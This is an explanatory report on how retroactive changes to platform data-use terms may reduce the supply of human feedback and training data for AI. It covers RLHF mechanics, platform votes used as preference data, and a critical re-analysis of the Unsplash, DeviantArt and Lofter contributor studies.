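# Changed data-use terms on online platforms and the supply of human feedback for AI

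## How online contributions become human feedback for AI

Online platforms such as Reddit, Stack Overflow, DeviantArt and Etsy depend on material from their users, including questions and answers, comments, pictures, shop listings, and votes on each other's work. The platforms pay few contributors and write the terms that all of them post under. Since 2020 a number of platforms have announced that they may sell this material or use it to train artificial intelligence, and some of the announcements have covered posts that were already years old. A change of terms is retroactive when it permits a new use of contributions made before it was announced. Contributors can do little about what a model has already learned from them, but they can stop supplying new material.

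AI developers want online contributions for two reasons. Most serve as plain text or images for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of writing. Some also record judgments, such as an upvote or an accepted answer, which show that somebody thought one piece of writing better than another. These judgments are a form of human feedback, which consists of people's ratings, rankings, corrections or votes on text or model outputs, used to train or test AI. Developers depend on feedback because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes people's recorded preferences as a proxy for that formula. Human oversight, the work of checking, judging and correcting what AI systems do, relies on the same willingness to judge, so it matters whether people keep offering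 their judgments.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to turn judgments into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early, clear example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in three steps to summarise Reddit posts.

For each post, the researchers first gathered several summaries, some from the current model, some from earlier versions and one from the post's author. They showed people two summaries at a time and asked which was better. One post came from a 20-year-old who was nervous about a first date at the beach. A model trained without human feedback summarised it as a beach date with a girl the writer had met a few days before. A model trained with feedback mentioned that this was the writer's first ever date, that the pair would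 cycle there, and that the writer was nervous. Each choice between summaries produces one record of preference data, which shows which of two or more answers a person judged better.

Next they fitted a reward model, a model trained on preference data to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It takes a post x and a summary and returns one number, r. The fit rests on a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

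P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the fuller summary of the beach post 1.5 and the thinner one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that a person prefers the fuller summary. Training then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose the fuller summary, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose the thinner one, the penalty is 1.31, and training adjusts the two scores so that the model would give that choice a higher probability next time. Only the differences between scores matter, and tens of thousands of comparisons are enough to estimate them fairly well.

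The last step is to train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

The fraction compares how probable the summary y is under the model in training with how probable it was under the model they started from, and β sets how heavily the difference is penalized. Without a penalty like this, training can drift toward odd text of a kind that no person ever judged, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

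People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate examples. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues found that correcting for length reduced it by only about five percentage points. The project used 64,832 comparisons, a tiny amount of data by pretraining standards.

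Comparisons also become less useful as a model changes, because developers learn most from judgments on the outputs of the model they are training, which show its current mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this need for fresh judgments and the cost and complexity of collection as the two main difficulties with preference data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also treats collection as a critical bottleneck. It therefore helps to distinguish the stock of contributions that a platform or developer already holds from the flow of new ones each month, since a change of terms can make the stock available while reducing the flow.

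### Platform votes as preference data

Reddit users supplied the OpenAI project with about three million posts and their own summaries of them, which the researchers filtered down to 123,169. The comparisons between summaries came from paid labellers, not Reddit voters. OpenAI recruited the labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their choices against the researchers' own. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

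A year later, Anthropic used the votes themselves. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, expected careful human comparisons to stay scarce and expensive, so they first trained on a cheaper substitute from public data dumps. They took pairs of answers to the same question from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They scored each answer by the logarithm (base 2) of one plus its upvotes, rounded, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes therefore scores 4 and is marked as better than an unaccepted one with three upvotes, which scores 2. Stack Exchange yielded 5.8 million training pairs, Reddit comments 1.1 million, and Wikipedia 1.4 million, the last from edits in which a volunteer had undone suspected vandalism.

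Models that had gone through this extra stage learned faster from small sets of purpose-made comparisons on quite different tasks, such as judging summaries or answering ethics questions. The votes clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters when there were only 500 comparisons to learn from, but helped less when there were 5,000.

The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset* (Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made the approach available to everyone. It contains 385,000 preferences drawn from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes only pairs in which the later comment scored higher. This corrects for timing, but the Stanford researchers acknowledge other limitations. Reddit shows a comment's score while people are voting, and a high score attracts further upvotes. Reddit's users are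 disproportionately male and from rich English-speaking countries. The comment that voters preferred is also not necessarily the more accurate one.

These projects date from a period when researchers took platform data from free dumps and interfaces without signing agreements with the platforms. That period has mostly ended, but researchers still use the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) relies on the Stanford votes for training and testing. A stronger example comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops some of the best-known open Chinese models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected every Stack Exchange vote they could, about 15 million pairs, and trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on them. When they added the result to their internal RLHF pipeline, scores on their in-house evaluations rose by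 4% to 8%.

They had first compared sources, using 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the Stack Exchange version scored 84.4, the Reddit version 77.0 and the Quora version 69.0. A version trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, so how a community judges answers seems to matter more than its subject. More votes made the models steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, but not at predicting matters of taste. Because all these votes concern text that people wrote, they cannot replace fresh judgments of a new model's own outputs. They can serve as a base for training on such judgments, and an old archive is enough for that.

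### Where laboratories say their feedback comes from now

European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who press a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise allow the use, and data from Anthropic employees' work with internal models. Anthropic also hires people through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026).

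OpenAI gives less detail about judgments. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, subject to opt-outs, as well as partnerships, synthetic data from earlier models, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals. It does not list ratings or preference data. OpenAI's shorter *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models.

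Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions platform votes. This is weak evidence that they no longer use them, because the categories they disclose are so broad. Anthropic names datasets from Hugging Face, which hosts the Stanford votes among many other collections, and OpenAI names "community and general-interest sites" among those it crawls. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized the big developers for having published no meaningful summaries four months after the duty took effect. They have since published some, which AIAL, a lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades from A+ to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the GPT-6 Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary C and D+. Outsiders cannot tell from the summaries how much any one platform contributes.

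Still, the documents suggest that the main supply of new judgments has moved from forum voters to paid workers and users of chat assistants. Like forum users, chat users contribute under terms that a company can rewrite.

### What a contributor grants, and what can change

People who post on a platform usually keep the copyright in their work and give the platform a licence to use it. The typical licence is worldwide, royalty-free (the platform owes no payment) and non-exclusive (the contributor may publish the same work elsewhere). It is often also perpetual and irrevocable, so closing an account does not end it, and it commonly allows the platform to pass the permission on to other companies. Platforms need some of these rights to display posts and keep backups, but the same broad wording may also permit uses that nobody had in mind when the contributor agreed to it.

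Developers who take a platform's data get it under a separate contract, which can be much more restrictive than the platform's contract with its users. When the Stanford researchers collected their votes, Reddit's terms for outside programmers stated that users own their content and offered only a "non-exclusive, non-transferable, non-sublicensable, and revocable license" to copy and display it. The Stanford group noted that they had no direct communication or written agreement with Reddit. A platform can therefore hold irrevocable permission from its users while giving developers permission it can withdraw, and this difference allows it to sell access to the data.

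Terms change in several ways, and contributors experience them differently. A platform may declare a new use for old material, for instance by adding AI training to its listed uses of uploads. Or it may sell access through a data licensing deal, in which an AI developer pays for users' contributions, as Stack Overflow did with OpenAI in 2024. Such a deal may not require new wording in the users' licence, and users may learn of it from the news.

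A company can also change the default from opt-in, where it uses data only after a person agrees, to opt-out, where it uses the data unless the person refuses. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded such a switch for Anthropic's chat assistant in August 2025. Anthropic set the effective date at 28 September and then moved it to 8 October. It describes the arrangement as using data "if you choose to allow us to". Both descriptions can be fair, since much depends on how the company presents the choice and what happens to people who ignore it. Wheeler points out that Anthropic may still process content a user reports through a feedback button, even if the user has opted out.

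### The incentive problem

The larger a platform's archive, the more tempted it is to change its data-use terms. Contributors cannot undo what they have written, and under an irrevocable licence they cannot withdraw permission either, so the platform gains by finding a new use for old posts whatever their authors think. The harm to the platform comes later, when people consider the change in deciding whether to post again. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem because the platform does best to promise restraint before people post, then break that promise once it has their posts.

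A small model makes the contributor's side precise. Let b be the net benefit a person gets from contributing (reputation, help in return, pleasure, sales), p the chance the person sees of an unwelcome reuse, and L the loss if it happens. The person contributes if

b > p × L

Suppose benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 10 across the population, and the loss from unwelcome reuse, L, is 10 for everyone. If people put the chance of such reuse at 0.1, everyone with a benefit above 1 contributes, which is 90% of them. If a retroactive change in terms raises their estimate to 0.5, the threshold rises to 5 and only 50% contribute. The drop comes from the change in belief, so a platform would lose no contributors by confirming reuse that its users already expected.

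Suppose, with numbers that are also invented, that the platform holds a million archived posts, receives 9,000 new ones a month, and can sell the archive for $1 million, or a dollar a post. The announcement cuts new posts to 5,000 a month. If a new post is also worth a dollar, the platform loses $4,000 a month and would take almost 21 years to lose what it gained from the sale. If each new post brings in $20 through advertising and visits, the platform loses $80,000 a month. Those losses would equal the sale revenue after twelve and a half months, so a manager who looks only at the first year's accounts would still sell.

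Some of the model's omissions matter more for AI training than its headline number does. The most serious is that it gives everyone the same loss. A professional illustrator whose style an image generator can copy has more at stake than a hobbyist, and some people are glad to help train a model. Suppose half the contributors are experts with a loss of 16 and half are casual users with a loss of 4. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 again cuts total participation from 90% to 50%, but the experts' share of those who remain drops from 47% to 20%. This is a selection effect, meaning that the data change because of who leaves rather than because those who stay behave differently. A reward model fitted to the remaining votes would be skewed toward casual users' preferences.

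The formula also ignores that many people never read terms or forget about them, so the real response may be weaker than it predicts. The response may also be stronger, because people post where others read and answer, and each departure lowers the benefit for those who stay. The formula cannot explain why anyone would delete old posts that a developer has already copied, since that protects very little. People who do this are angry or hope to force the platform to back down, and the model includes neither motive. It also treats contributing as a yes-or-no decision.

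### Telling the causes of a decline apart

In practice, contributors can do more than accept or refuse, and each response has different visible effects. Exit means closing the account or no longer taking part, which reduces the number of active accounts. Withholding means keeping the account but posting less or posting the work elsewhere, so the number of accounts holds steady while posts per account fall. With lower effort, even the number of posts may hold up, and shorter answers would be visible only in the contents. Lower effort is the most difficult response for human feedback because careless votes look exactly like considered ones.

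Substitution occurs when people stop using a platform because a chatbot meets the same need, and they would do so whatever the platform's terms. It is hard to distinguish from a response to new terms using participation totals alone. In the model, if the chance of unwelcome reuse stays at 0.1 but chatbots reduce everyone's benefit from the platform by 4 points, a person needs an original benefit above 5 to keep contributing. Participation then falls from 90% to 50%, the same fall as after the change of terms. Most of the changes in terms discussed here came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a decline in participation after an announcement is weak evidence that the new terms caused it.

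Researchers often estimate the effect of new terms with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose platform A changes its terms and its weekly posts fall from 1,000 to 700, a drop of 30%. Platform B, which serves similar people and keeps its terms the same, falls from 500 to 400 over the same period, a drop of 20%. The 20% is an estimate of how much A would have fallen anyway because of chatbots, holidays or anything else that affected both platforms, and the remaining 10 percentage points are the estimated effect of the new terms. This assumes that A would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as B. Researchers cannot test that assumption directly, but they can check whether the two platforms followed similar trends in the months before the change. The assumption is more doubtful if chatbots are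 much better at A's subject than at B's.

The comparison is harder when contributors react to news about the platforms' terms. If 25 of platform B's 400 posts come from people who left A in protest, then B would have fallen to 375 without them, a drop of 25%, and the true effect on A is 5 points instead of 10. The method can also understate the effect. B's users may see what happened at A, expect their own platform to do the same, and start posting less before B changes its terms, so A's change reduces posting in the comparison group too.

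## Unsplash: photographs released for AI training in 2020

Unsplash is a stock-photography site whose licence lets anyone use a photo, commercially or not, without paying or crediting the photographer, even after the photographer removes it from the site. On 6 August 2020, the company announced two datasets of its photos for machine-learning researchers. The Full dataset covered every photo on the site, about two million at the time, and was available only to approved applicants for non-commercial research. The Lite dataset covered 25,000 nature photos, and anyone could use it commercially, including to train AI. Contributors got no payment and no opt-out, though they could delete their photos or accounts.

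The release included records of human judgment as well as pictures. PetaPixel's *Unsplash Releases 2 Million Images as Massive Open-Source Dataset* (2020) lists view and download counts among the contents, along with the collections users had sorted photos into.

The release changed little about contributors' legal rights, because the licence already allowed commercial reuse. But it made reuse much easier and named AI as a purpose. In the model above, this probably raised p, a contributor's estimate of the chance of unwelcome reuse.

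Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, measured whether people contributed less after their photos went into the Lite dataset. Their study, still a working paper, avoids two of the difficulties described above. The affected and unaffected contributors used the same site, so general changes to the site reached both groups. The first two years of data end before August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became available to anyone with a good home computer, so few people can have stopped posting in that period because a generator met their needs. DeviantArt and Lofter, two platforms for artists, added their own generators, which makes the causes harder to separate there.

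### How Unsplash chose the photographs

Unsplash's head of data science gave the researchers the database query that produced the Lite dataset. The query selected up to 25,000 photos that were still on the site, that image-recognition software had tagged "nature" with more than 90% confidence, and that Unsplash's editors had picked out as especially good ("curated"). Because the query specified no sorting order, the database returned eligible photos in whatever order was fastest. Photos with higher confidence scores tended to come earlier, but the scores explained very little of the order.

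Some contributors therefore had eligible photos left out of the dataset for reasons unrelated to the photographer. Peukert and colleagues compared the 8,298 people who had at least one photo in the Lite dataset with 3,754 people who had eligible photos but none in it. They treat which group a contributor fell into as close to random.

The selection was closer to random for photographs than for photographers. If each eligible photo had a 50% chance of selection, someone with one eligible photo would have a 50% chance of being in the affected group, and someone with five would have a 97% chance. Prolific photographers therefore ended up mostly in the affected group. Before the release, affected contributors uploaded an average of 3.44 photos a month, compared with 1.33 for the controls.

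### Fewer uploads, few closed accounts

Peukert and colleagues use difference-in-differences to estimate that inclusion reduced uploads by 1.11 photos a month. This is a 38% fall from the affected group's earlier average of 2.90 (slightly lower than the figure above). Using two broader control groups, which resemble the affected contributors less, they estimate larger falls of 47% and 50%. The share of affected contributors who uploaded anything in a given month fell by 6.9 percentage points from 26%.

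Uploads fell by 22% among contributors with one photo in the dataset, who made up about 60% of those affected, and by 45% among those with several. The researchers take this difference as a sign that contributors knew their work was included. Unsplash had publicized the release on its blog and in a newsletter that new members receive by default. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from Esade, a co-author's university, acknowledges that nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less.

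Professionals seem to have reacted more strongly. Affected contributors who advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by about 1.6 photos a month, and the others by 0.7. When professionals are identified by their equipment instead, the falls are about 1.2 and 0.7, but this measure is loose because owning a Canon or Nikon camera is enough to count as professional. Both comparisons are in photos rather than percentages, and professionals may have had more uploads to cut.

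The effect grew from about a third of earlier uploads in the first two years to 49% after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out and newspapers began to write about how good AI images had become.

Few people closed their accounts. By May 2023, 96.2% of the controls' accounts still existed. The share was 0.75 percentage points lower in the affected group, and the gap was 0.84 points among people with at least two uploads. Only the second estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The text of an earlier version of the paper reverses this result, giving deletion rates of 3% for affected accounts and 4% for controls, when the table implies about 4.5% and 3.8%.

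By contrast, photos in the Lite dataset were more likely to stay on Unsplash, by 2.2 percentage points against a base of 90.8%, and by 1.1 points when comparing photos by the same person. This is probably because the dataset consisted entirely of editors' picks, which people have more reason to keep. Deleting photos that developers had already copied would also have achieved little. If contributors reacted to the release, they did so mostly by withholding new work.

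### The unequal starting point

The 38% figure depends on the assumption that the two groups would have lost the same number of uploads without the release. They might instead have lost the same percentage. Because the affected group started at a much higher level, it would then have lost more uploads even without the release, and the difference would look like an effect of the release.

Suppose the release had no influence on anyone and everyone's uploads halved after June 2020 for other reasons. The affected group would drop from 3.44 to 1.72 photos a month, a loss of 1.72, and the controls from 1.33 to 0.67, a loss of about 0.67. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second loss from the first, which would give an apparent effect of 1.05 fewer photos a month, nearly as large as the study's estimate of 1.11.

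A shared fall of that size is quite plausible. Both groups contain only people who had joined by June 2020. Until then, newcomers' first uploads kept raising the average. After that, nobody could enter either group, and existing members kept losing interest, as members of any site do. The study's averages also suggest a shared fall. Across both groups and all months, people uploaded about 1.46 photos a month. If the controls' uploads had stayed level and the affected group's had fallen by only 1.11, the average would have been about 1.8 or higher. If the data cover the same months for everyone, these figures imply that the controls' uploads fell by roughly half and the affected group's by roughly 60%. That would leave an effect of perhaps 10% to 25%.

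Peukert and colleagues offer several checks that bear on this problem. They show that the gap between the groups was steady in the 18 months before the release, which weakens most rival explanations, such as the affected group already being in decline. The steady gap does not help much with this problem, because uploads in both groups were roughly flat during those months. Flat uploads would look the same whether the groups would later fall by equal amounts or by equal percentages.

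They also describe the drop as immediate, which would normally suggest a reaction to the release rather than a gradual loss of interest. However, their "after" period starts on 25 June 2020, when Unsplash created the Lite dataset, six weeks before the public announcement. Any fall in July therefore cannot be a response to the announcement. Newcomers also stopped entering the two groups in June.

Another check uses the logarithm of one plus the number of uploads. Logarithms usually turn equal percentage changes into equal differences, as this comparison requires. But 87% of the monthly counts are zero, so one has to be added before taking the logarithm, and this no longer holds for small numbers. Suppose everyone uploaded their group's average number of photographs and then halved that number. The affected group's logarithm would fall by 0.49 and the controls' by 0.34. The difference of 0.15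 is close to the study's estimate of 0.16, and it would again arise without any effect of the release.

Poisson regression, a method for counts, can handle zeros and compares percentage changes directly. The researchers ran it on all contributors and then without the most prolific 1%, 5% and 10%. Converted into percentages, the results differ greatly from those of the main method:

| Contributors included | Main method | Poisson regression |
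|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | +6% (not significant) |
| Without the top 1% | −45% | −5% (not significant) |
| Without the top 5% | −44% | −16% |
| Without the top 10% | −40% | −18% |

For all contributors, the 95% confidence interval of the Poisson estimate runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 35%, so it excludes the 38% fall. Peukert and colleagues prefer the main method because a few very heavy users dominate the Poisson estimate, and because Poisson regression relies on its own assumption that the groups would have changed by equal percentages. Both reasons are fair, but their description of the results as "broadly robust" to the change of method is generous, because the full-sample effect disappears and the others shrink by more than half.

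The Instagram comparison is a less persuasive check than it first appears. For 1,084 contributors, the researchers could also count Instagram posts. The release reduced this group's Unsplash uploads by an estimated 0.51 a month and their Instagram posts by 0.001, so the affected photographers do not seem to have given up photography or moved their work to Instagram. But the affected photographers and the comparison group had posted on Instagram at nearly the same rate beforehand, 0.97 and 0.90 a month. If everyone's Instagram posts had halved, the calculation would have given an effect of only 0.035, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. An equal percentage fall in both groups would therefore produce the same contrast between the sites. The sample also leans towards less active Instagram users, because the researchers could see only each person's 20 latest posts.

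The best evidence for a real effect comes from people with a single photo in the dataset. They had uploaded 1.40 photos a month, close to the controls' rate, so unequal starting points matter far less for them. Their uploads still fell by 0.31 a month more than the controls' did. A halving of uploads in both groups would explain about 0.04 of that difference if the controls started at 1.33 a month, or 0.2 if they started at 1, the rounder figure the researchers also give, so some effect remains in either case. People with several photos started at 5.10 a month, and a halving in both groups would explain most of their estimated fall of 2.28. The contrast between the estimated falls of 22% for one photo and 45% for several is therefore weak evidence that people reacted more when more of their work was included.

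Together, the estimates suggest that the release discouraged contributors, but by about 10% to 20% rather than 40%. The true effect could be larger if the controls also reacted, since their photos were in the Full dataset and they could read the same announcement.

### Which photographs stopped arriving

A drop in new photos matters more for AI training if the photos also become less varied. To check whether they did, Peukert and colleagues compared each new photo with the photos that contributors had uploaded before June 2019. They based the comparison on the photos' keywords, which average about ten per photo. A program called Word2Vec turned each keyword into a list of 100 numbers, giving similar lists to words used in similar contexts, and the researchers averaged the lists for each photo. They then calculated the cosine similarity between these averages, which is 1 when two lists point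 in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

They measure variety by a new photo's average similarity to the old stock, and novelty by the number of old photos that are very similar to it. New photos from both groups were becoming less similar to the old stock, but more slowly in the affected group. Relative to the controls, the affected group's new photos became about 5% more similar to the stock on average. Their number of near-matches, also relative to the controls, rose by 29% with a similarity threshold of 0.8 and by 14% with a threshold of 0.9.

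When the researchers compared each person's work only with their own earlier work, most of this disappeared. Average similarity rose by less than 2%, and the increases in near-matches were no longer statistically significant. So the change came mainly from who was still uploading, a selection effect of the kind described earlier, in which the people who stop contributing had been supplying the more unusual material.

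Keywords are a crude way to judge photographs because they give some indication of the range of subjects but almost none of composition, light or skill. Two very different pictures of a mountain lake can share all their tags, and an original picture with ordinary tags counts as repetitive.

Unsplash's editors do judge those qualities, and the affected group's curated uploads fell by about 60%, much more than its uploads overall. The researchers see a possible decline in artistic quality. But curated uploads would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the study selected people who had already had photos curated. About a fifth of the affected group's earlier uploads were curated, compared with 6% of the site's library, and a group chosen for past success usually does less well afterwards. Comparison with the controls corrects for part of this, since they had curated work too, but they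 probably had less of it and so a smaller decline to expect.

Peukert and colleagues also estimate how such changes would affect AI models. They suggest, for example, that the loss of novelty could lower output quality by 4.5% to 11.5%. To get these figures, they combined their results with other researchers' experiments on different tasks, such as guessing where a photo was taken. They describe the exercise as speculation, and they did not train a model on the reduced flow of photos.

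### Unsplash+ and a new owner

Two other events may have affected uploads during the study. Getty Images, a large commercial picture agency, bought Unsplash in March 2021. In October 2022, the site introduced a paid subscription, Unsplash+. Getty Images' *Unsplash launches Unsplash+, a new unlimited subscription offering exclusive content* (2022) describes a library of pictures commissioned from Unsplash contributors and available only to subscribers. Contributors are paid, and the licence forbids using the pictures for machine learning.

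By April 2024, affected contributors were three times as likely as the controls to be in the Unsplash+ programme. Peukert and colleagues interpret this as a strategic response by people who wanted to be paid and to keep their work out of AI training. They may be right, but Unsplash commissions the programme's pictures and would naturally approach prolific photographers whose work its editors had already picked. Those photographers were concentrated in the affected group from the start.

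The programme is another possible explanation for the larger fall after August 2022, since it began only two months later. Photographers making exclusive pictures for pay have less time to make free ones. If this happened, part of the decline on the free site came from work moving behind a paywall, out of reach of AI developers. That still reduces the supply of training data, but the cause would be the offer of paid work rather than resentment of the free site's terms.

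Unsplash has also become more restrictive about its free photos. In the help page *What do you mean by “compiling images to replicate a similar or competing service”?*, Santos states that using the site's images for machine learning or AI "is restricted" and refers readers to the dataset programme. Unsplash still offers the Lite dataset for commercial use, but the Full dataset, which has grown to more than 5.4 million photos, is still only for non-commercial use.

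### From 8,298 contributors to the whole library

The Lite dataset affected about 4% of Unsplash's contributors. Peukert and colleagues also ask what would have happened if the company had opened the entire library to commercial AI developers, much as a copyright exception for AI training might do.

The number of photos per contributor rose 51%, from 9.72 in June 2020 to 14.65 in May 2023. The paper estimates that the increase would have been 52% without the Lite release. If the release had included every contributor, and all had responded like the affected group by uploading at about 60% of the normal rate, the increase would have been 0.6 × 52%, or 31%. Since 31 is 39% less than 51, the paper concludes that the flow of new photos would have fallen by 39%. This is essentially the original 38% estimate applied to everyone. The paper's introduction puts the loss at "half", which the calculation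 does not support.

The calculation also gives a figure of 386,264 missing photos, which does not match the 39% loss. Unsplash gained about 3.03 million photos over the period, so 386,264 is only 13% of the gain, while a 39% loss would be about 1.2 million photos. The figure is too low because the researchers multiplied the lost growth per contributor by the size of the old library, which leaves out the 70% increase in the number of contributors.

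The paper's estimate that the actual release reduced the site's uploads by 2% has a different weakness, because it gives every contributor equal weight although the affected ones uploaded far more than the average member. If 8,298 people each uploaded 1.11 fewer photos a month for 35 months, the site lost about 322,000 photos, or roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise have received. If the true effect was 10% to 20%, the loss would be closer to 3% to 5%.

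Applying any of these figures to the whole library assumes that ordinary members would respond like nature photographers with curated work, and that newcomers would join at the same rate if they knew the terms in advance. The second assumption is especially doubtful, because people who object to AI training might never sign up and so would not appear in a study of existing contributors. But those who did sign up would have accepted the use from the start, so they would have less reason to contribute less later. Including everyone would also remove the sense of being singled out, which may have been part of what bothered the photographers in 2020.

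## DeviantArt and Lofter: image generators on artists' platforms

Unsplash never withdrew its 2020 release, so its case doesn't show whether contributors return when a company gives in to protest. Two platforms for artists did give in. DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest art sites, reversed a default on AI training within two days in November 2022. Lofter, a Chinese site for illustration, photography and fan works, took an image generator offline two days after launching it in March 2023. Researchers found that artists on both sites posted less in the months that followed. These findings are the best available evidence of how contributors may respond to later reversals, such as Etsy's partial one in 2026.

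### What DeviantArt's default covered

On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt launched DreamUp, which makes pictures from written prompts. It runs on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained on images from across the web, probably including many from DeviantArt. DeviantArt also introduced a "noai" flag, a line of code through which artists could ask AI developers not to train on a work. The flag was off by default, and artists had to turn it on one work at a time. After many complaints, DeviantArt turned it on for every work. Artnet News' *DeviantArt’s New A.I. Generator Angers Artists* puts the delay at less than 12 hours, while other accounts put it at up to two days.

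Many artists believed that the default had put their work into DreamUp's own training data, which DeviantArt denies. In *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, the company says it "did not, does not, and will not" use members' works to train DreamUp or add them to other companies' training sets. Its executives told The Verge in November 2022 that DreamUp was the standard version of Stable Diffusion. The flag was meant for outside developers, who were already copying images from the site, and none of them had agreed to respect it.

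The default therefore removed no protection that artists previously had. But by leaving the flag off, DeviantArt appeared to consent on the artists' behalf, and it explained the setting badly. A separate form let artists ask DeviantArt to block their names from DreamUp prompts. According to Plagiarism Today's *Lessons from DeviantArt’s AI Debacle* (2022), users mistook this form, which required human review, for the way to opt a whole account out of training. Popular Science's *DeviantArt’s AI image generator aims to give more power to artists* (2022) also described the opt-out as covering future versions of DreamUp. As with Unsplash, the announcement probably changed contributors' expectations more than their legal position.

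The reversal was also narrow, since DreamUp stayed on the site and DeviantArt could not remove anyone's work from a model that Stability AI had already trained. Dazed's *I feel betrayed* reported that many artists called the change "meaningless", and at least one illustrator deactivated his account.

### Fewer works on DeviantArt, little change on Instagram

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) measured how much artists posted before and after the launch. The sample was drawn from people whose work had appeared in DeviantArt's daily featured section before 2021. Lin excluded those who had tagged any work as AI-made, then compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of physical crafts such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork, who have less to fear from image generators. The data run from January 2021 to December 2023 and cover 178,092 artist-months. Relative to the craft makers, digital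 artists posted 21% fewer works after the launch (95% confidence interval about 6% to 34%).

This figure comes from Poisson regression and is the largest of Lin's six main estimates. The other five range from 10% to 19%. They cap extreme months, drop the most erratic artists or use a linear method like the Unsplash study's. Some relative fall looks likely, because the craft makers posted more to begin with (1.97 works a month against 1.43), and the unequal starting point that probably inflated the Unsplash result therefore works in the opposite direction here. But part of the gap comes from the craft makers posting slightly more after the launch.

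Lin found no significant difference in how many artists stopped posting altogether. However, Lin collected the data about ten months after the launch, so they exclude anyone who had already closed an account in protest. If more digital artists than craft makers left, the true loss is larger than 21%.

Lin also counted Instagram posts for 1,467 of the artists. In this group, digital artists' posting fell by 24% on DeviantArt relative to the craft makers, but by only 6% on Instagram, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They seem to have continued making art but kept some of it off DeviantArt. Because Lin compares percentages, this contrast avoids the main flaw in the Unsplash study's Instagram check. The estimates are still imprecise, with confidence intervals running from no change to a 42% fall on DeviantArt, and from an 18% fall to an 8% rise on Instagram.

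Including the 539 digital artists who used AI, whom Lin set aside, changes the result for AI developers. These artists each posted about 5.3 works a month on average before the launch, and their output then rose by an estimated 55% relative to the craft makers. That is roughly 1,560 extra works a month in total, compared with the 1,320 or so that the other digital artists withheld. The total flow of digital art from the two groups may therefore have held steady while the share made without AI fell. AI users who joined later posted even more. Those who joined in August 2023 averaged about 1,500 works a month in their first three months.

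Sorting artists by whether they used AI also affects the 21% estimate, because it excludes digital artists who welcomed the new tools but keeps those who were discouraged.

### Whether artists held back their best work

Fewer uploads would be worse for training if artists kept their best pictures off DeviantArt. To check this, Lin matched works across DeviantArt and Instagram by title, description, date and tags. In a random sample of 150, 85% were correctly matched or unmatched. For each digital artist, Lin then compared works posted on both sites with works posted only on Instagram, using Instagram likes and comments to measure quality. If artists had begun to keep their best work off DeviantArt, likes for the works they still posted there should have fallen relative to likes for the Instagram-only works.

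Before the launch, works that artists also posted on DeviantArt received about 9% more likes on Instagram than works they did not, so artists had been choosing slightly better pieces for DeviantArt. Lin found no significant change in this gap after the launch. But the confidence interval for the change runs from a 12% fall to a 30% rise, so artists could have entirely stopped choosing better work for DeviantArt without the test detecting it. The comparison using comments has the same limitation.

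Likes also depend on an artist's following, the time of posting and Instagram's recommendations, and an unusual picture may get fewer than a familiar one. The measure cannot detect a loss of variety like the one Peukert and colleagues saw in Unsplash keywords. It also would not detect if an artist posted a smaller or watermarked copy on DeviantArt, which is less useful for training.

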